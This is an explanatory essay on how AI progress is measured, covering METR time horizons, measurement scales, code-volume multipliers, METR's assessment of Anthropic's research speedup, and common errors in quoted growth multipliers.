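Developers used to publish a model's parameter count and the amount of text they trained it on, and anyone could multiply the two to estimate compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts. Outsiders can still estimate compute from, for example, a company's chips and the length of a training run, but with much more uncertainty. The AI Futures Project, for instance, guessed that no company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5 by the end of 2025, but could not rule out that one had. Anthropic's December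 disclosure of an upper limit for "most" of its 2026 models doesn't help much, because a test needs a figure for each model.

Much of the evidence about capability also comes from one place. Costa counted 71 quantitative results, and 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon measurements. He converts this concentration into an effective number of sources:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

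The squared shares add up to 0.542, so the record is about as diverse as 1.85 sources of equal size. If METR's tasks favour one kind of model, most of the results share that bias, and more METR measurements won't remove it.

Changing the test can alter a trend as much as a change in AI progress does. Costa compared METR's two task sets and found a log-log slope of 1.206, so a series that doubled every seven months on the old set would double every 5.8 months on the new one. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project cites the faster trend on the new set as one reason for revising its forecasting model.

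The size of this effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which gives a doubling time between 5.0 and 6.9 months. Costa's method treats the old measurements as exact, and random errors in them would make the estimated slope too low. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would require about 31 systems measured on both versions.

Even the choice of scale can change the answer. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope between them was 1.31 in ordinary percentages, which suggests that MMLU-Pro widens the differences between models by about a third, but 0.98 in log-odds, which suggests almost no change.

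But Costa's figures describe only his sample, not all public evidence on AI. He chose the systems for an analysis of compute and capability that relied on METR's results, so METR was bound to make up a large share. Ho and colleagues assembled a far broader record from 38 benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues also measured or estimated time horizons for several open-weight models with known compute, a combination missing from Costa's sample.

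His main conclusion holds despite these objections, because a broader sample of benchmarks would not reveal how much compute closed developers used. It would be easier to measure more time horizons. Running METR's tasks on the 35 open-weight models in the audit, which already have compute estimates, would raise the number of systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon from seven to 42. The open-weight models trail the closed frontier, so the results might not apply to it, but there would be enough systems to hindcast time horizons from compute and from the date on the same models.

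## Why does a tenfold rise in a headline number not mean a tenfold rise in capability?

Capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can say what ten times as much of it would be. A headline multiplier, a growth figure quoted as "N times", always measures something else, such as computation, money or the length of a task. For example, *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizons of recent models have doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Over a year, the same progress would raise the share of METR's tasks that the best model can complete by only about 20 percentage points.

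### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Cold, mild and hot form an ordinal scale of temperature, which gives the order of the categories but not the size of the gaps between them.

Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit, 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, a rise of 36% instead of 100%.

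The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so multiples on it have a physical meaning. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is an increase from 283 to 293 kelvins, or 3.5%.

A multiplier makes sense only on a ratio scale. Most AI metrics have one, but for something other than capability.

| Metric | Scale | What a tenfold change means |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Ratio | Ten times as many arithmetic operations |
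| Price of a fixed score | Ratio | A tenfold fall buys ten times as many answers of the same quality |
| Revenue | Ratio | Customers pay ten times as much |
| Uplift | Ratio | Each user produces ten times as much |
| Time horizon | Ratio | The model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people ten times as long |
| Benchmark score | Ratio | Ten times as many correct answers, which is impossible from a score above 10% |
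| Loss | Ratio | A tenth of the prediction error, which is out of reach because text is partly unpredictable |
| Elo rating | Interval | Nothing, but a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten |
| ECI | Interval if its formula is right, otherwise ordinal | Nothing |

Gregory Lewis compares headline numbers with scores on a school test. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right has 50% more correct answers than one who gets four, but is not 50% better at maths. Inferring maths ability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to the ability the test measures, and then from that ability to the one people care about. A loose relationship at each step is enough to show who is probably better, but showing how many times better would require both relationships to be almost exact.

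Elo ratings have the same limitation, even though they convert directly into odds of winning, which are a ratio scale. The best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds against a human are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

The ECI's zero is arbitrary. When Epoch AI changed the scale, GPT-5's score went from 2.65 to 150. The gaps between scores are less arbitrary, and Epoch AI treats equal gaps as roughly equal steps in capability, but their sizes depend on the S-curve it assumes for every benchmark. On that curve, if a benchmark has a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% takes two. Lewis argues that other curves would fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

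Physicists once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly because the two liquids don't expand at quite the same rate. Physicists eventually used the theory of heat to define a scale that didn't depend on the liquid. AI has no such theory yet, and its measures disagree much more than the thermometers did.

### The same progress on two axes

Progress since 2024 looks like a fairly straight line on a chart of ECI scores, but it curves steeply upwards on a chart of time horizons in minutes. Lewis argues that the two charts show nearly the same data on different axes.

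Both measures fit the same kind of S-curve to test results, but METR's version expresses ability as the logarithm of the time horizon. METR also tests models on essentially the same set of tasks, so the percentage that a model completes, its raw score, almost determines its horizon. Lewis found that the horizon doubles for about every 6 points of raw score:

time horizon ∝ 2^(raw score ÷ 6)

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes, which is 2.5 times as long, or 1.3 doublings. At 6 percentage points per doubling, Opus 4.6 completed about 8 points more of the tasks, so the same upgrade can be accurately described as either a 2.5-fold or an 8-point improvement.

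Lewis thinks it is absurd to treat capability as proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to Opus 4.5's horizon of 293 minutes, so AI would have advanced further in under three months than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5. Measurement error could explain part of this jump, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. But Opus 4.5 also more than doubled the horizon of Opus 4.1. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would also have been about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

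Discounting the horizon by a constant factor doesn't avoid the absurd results, because the ratio between models stays the same. If real work is five times as hard as METR's tidy tasks, the horizon on real work is 144 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 59 for Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6's is still 2.5 times as long. Avoiding those results requires a different kind of scale, such as a logarithmic one.

Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder. A maths student might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a researcher an hour, though both can do a times table in seconds. If human times do rise this way, a model that improves steadily on harder and harder tasks will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

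This explanation is plausible, though Lewis doesn't prove it. Even if it's right, the time horizon is just as useful for forecasting later time horizons, because a steady doubling time is a trend whatever causes it.

### Is time the natural unit?

The best argument for taking time horizons at face value is that employers pay for labour by the hour. A ten-hour job costs a company about ten times as much as a one-hour job, so a model that can do the longer job saves ten times as much per job. On this view, time is the right unit, and a logarithmic scale understates the value of the progress.

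Lewis accepts that this makes some sense if capability means economic usefulness rather than intelligence. But the value of one task differs from the value of all the work a model can do. Suppose a company spends half its programming hours on tasks that take under two hours, 30% on tasks of two to 20 hours, and the rest on longer ones. If a model could do everything up to its horizon, a tenfold rise in that horizon, from two hours to 20, would increase its share of the work from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6.

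Similarly, the speed of returning programmers in METR's productivity trials rose by about 45% while time horizons rose about fivefold. The mismatch can also go the other way, as when coding agents changed the way many programmers work while the time horizon followed its existing trend.

A task's length also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster at tasks taken from maintaining its code than the people it hired to do the same tasks. That difference is as large as a year of growth at the fastest measured rate.

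### Eight times the code

An increase in one activity also produces a smaller increase in the overall result. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged 8 times as much code a day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined in July how much more research this represented.

The simplest version treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results:

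researcher output = code^α × other work^(1 − α)

If coding is half the job, α is 0.5. With 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises to about 2.8 times its original level (the square root of 8).

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests roughly this relationship:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour raises the pace by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times.

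AI also tends to write longer code than people do for the same task. Kwa's central estimate is that, in METR's early 2025 trial, the ten programmers who finished tasks both with and without AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines with it. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, measured at the length people write without AI. The last column uses a larger adjustment from Kwa's colleague Nate Rush.

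| Quantity | As reported | Code 1.83 times as wordy | Wordier code, much of it of little value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent code per contributor | 8 times | 4.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Researcher output | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Coding was half the job.** This was roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked. A share of 30% would make the pace 1.4 times the old one, and 70% would make it 2.2 times.
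- **AI didn't help with other work.** This makes the estimate too low if AI also helps researchers read, plan or analyse results.
- **Each line is worth as much as before.** The adjustment for wordiness relaxes this, but its 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, which puts the pace anywhere from 1.4 to 1.7 times.
- **Researchers divide their time sensibly.** If they write code because AI has made it fun, the volume of code overstates its value.
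- **Greenblatt's exponents are right.** Nobody has measured them precisely.

The result depends less on how well code can replace other work, which Kwa tested with a more general formula. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time to the tasks that now hold them up. Producing 8 times as much code would then imply that AI made coding about 23 times faster and that coding now takes only 17% of their time. If code is a good substitute, they would spend 83% of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed. Researcher output rises 2.7 times in the first case and 2.9 times in the second. These figures are close partly by coincidence, because the effects nearly cancel for multipliers near 7.4, and the multiplier here is 8.

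Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents had raised researcher output about 2.5 times, though a notice on the analysis says that others at METR disagree. Rush thinks a doubling is plausible but that Kwa relied too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the argument for a doubling fails.

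Tom Cunningham calls extras that people would never have bothered to write by hand "Cadillac tasks". For example, an engineer might ask an AI for an elaborate chart because it takes only a minute, even though a plain one would do. The speedup over making that chart by hand is huge, but the chart adds little to the research.

Rush also questions who counts as a contributor. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so a change in who writes code could change the average. Some of the code may also be for products, which bring in customers without improving the next model.

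Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address Rush's point about low-value code, which could easily increase as code takes less effort to produce.

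### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later estimated the pace of research more directly, by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

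Most but not all of the team thought that progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, and this finding covers only well-specified tasks.

| Quantity | Estimate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The interval covers error in the scores but not the choice of models |
| The same, with other statistical assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
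| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A subjective estimate |

A model can improve twice as fast without becoming twice as capable, because "twice as fast" describes the rate of improvement. Comparing rates also requires an interval scale, on which a point gained in 2026 is the same size as a point gained in 2024. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes partly from doubt about this, since it includes different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed.

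METR had unusual access, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The records still gave METR information that outsiders lack, and Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It did not verify how Anthropic divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, because Anthropic dropped that check midway through. Readers also can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

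*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, offers a rival explanation. The ECI record began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models were improving faster, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore roughly doubled once, and Anthropic's speedup may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year after OpenAI's.

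METR agrees that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025 but thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Future scores could help decide between these views, because a late gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's models improving at a new, steady rate, while growing help from AI should keep raising the rate.

Small differences in these figures can have large consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the speed of progress. In August the company said publicly that the speedup had not reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of this assessment put the central estimate just below 2 and called a speedup above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*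 (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

People can easily drop the qualifications when they repeat the result. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That is a fair short summary, but it omits the wide range and the fact that the result is limited to well-specified tasks.

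### Twelve times more productive, twice the progress

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate than METR did. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their work about twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions.

In principle, a twelvefold gain for each person and a twofold gain in progress could both be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the labour uplift it would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

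1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Compute isn't growing any faster, so algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would need to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
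3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough total is tenfold.

On this estimate, the equivalent of every researcher working ten times faster only doubles the rate of progress. Under Greenblatt's formula alone, the same tenfold gain would make progress 3.5 times as fast, because the formula leaves out Cotra's first and third steps. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. Its closeness to the employees' twelvefold is weak support, because the poll was so informal and each of her steps could easily be off by a factor of 1.5.

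Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the result rules out the strongest versions of the view that a lack of compute holds research back. If AI labour has doubled the pace without faster growth in compute, extra labour must help. He adds that compute could still become the main limit later. The argument depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speedup.

Productivity surveys have other problems, including how their questions are worded. When Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. "How much faster do you finish your tasks?" and "How much more do you get done that matters?" can have very different answers. METR (2026) therefore asks about speed and value separately in its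 own survey, but still finds that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's staff survey little weight in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

### Four common faults in quoted multipliers

Comparing growth in an input with growth in an output makes the input look more impressive than it is. In 2024 Epoch AI compared the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute with some of the fastest technological expansions on record: mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (twofold a year), solar capacity in the 2000s (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing from 2008 to 2015 (3.3-fold). The growth rates are correct, but compute is an input to AI development, while phones in use, solar capacity and sequenced genomes are outputs.

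A fairer comparison would measure what the compute produces. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 if algorithms stay the same. At that rate, fivefold growth in compute about doubles the horizon, which is no faster than the spread of mobile phones. Better algorithms lengthen the horizon further, but the compute figure doesn't include them. In chess and weather forecasting, too, exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains in performance.

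Multiplying overlapping factors counts the same gain twice. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year, and that hardware improved 1.43-fold a year. Multiplying these gives 7.6, but the price fall already includes the cheaper hardware. Anthropic's figures of eight times the code and a twelvefold gain in speed also overlap, because both measure how much AI helps the same people, so their product, 96, has no useful meaning.

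Annualising a few months of growth magnifies anything unusual about those months. Converting a quarterly growth factor to a yearly one means raising it to the fourth power, so a company that triples its sales in a quarter is growing at an annualised rate of 81-fold, while one that grows 2.5-fold is growing at 39-fold. Todd calculated an eightfold annualised rate for early 2026. At that rate, the leading AI companies' combined revenue would have grown from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $200 billion by the end of November. The latest figures for Anthropic and OpenAI total about $131 billion.

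Capability scores have the same problem. Claude Mythos Preview came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's index. A trend line with a bend at Opus 4.6 rises 67 points a year from that point, more than four times the earlier rate. Extending that line from Mythos Preview's score of about 161 gives 200 by early November. Claude Fable 5.2 then set the record on Epoch AI's similar index with 174. Progress had sped up, but by much less than fourfold.

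A headline number taken from the best task overstates the typical trend. The 900-fold yearly price fall in Epoch AI's study, for example, was 18 times the median and was based on only four prices. The tenfold yearly growth in time horizons also depends on the choice of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* cautions that METR's tasks cover only coding, which AI companies work especially hard to improve.
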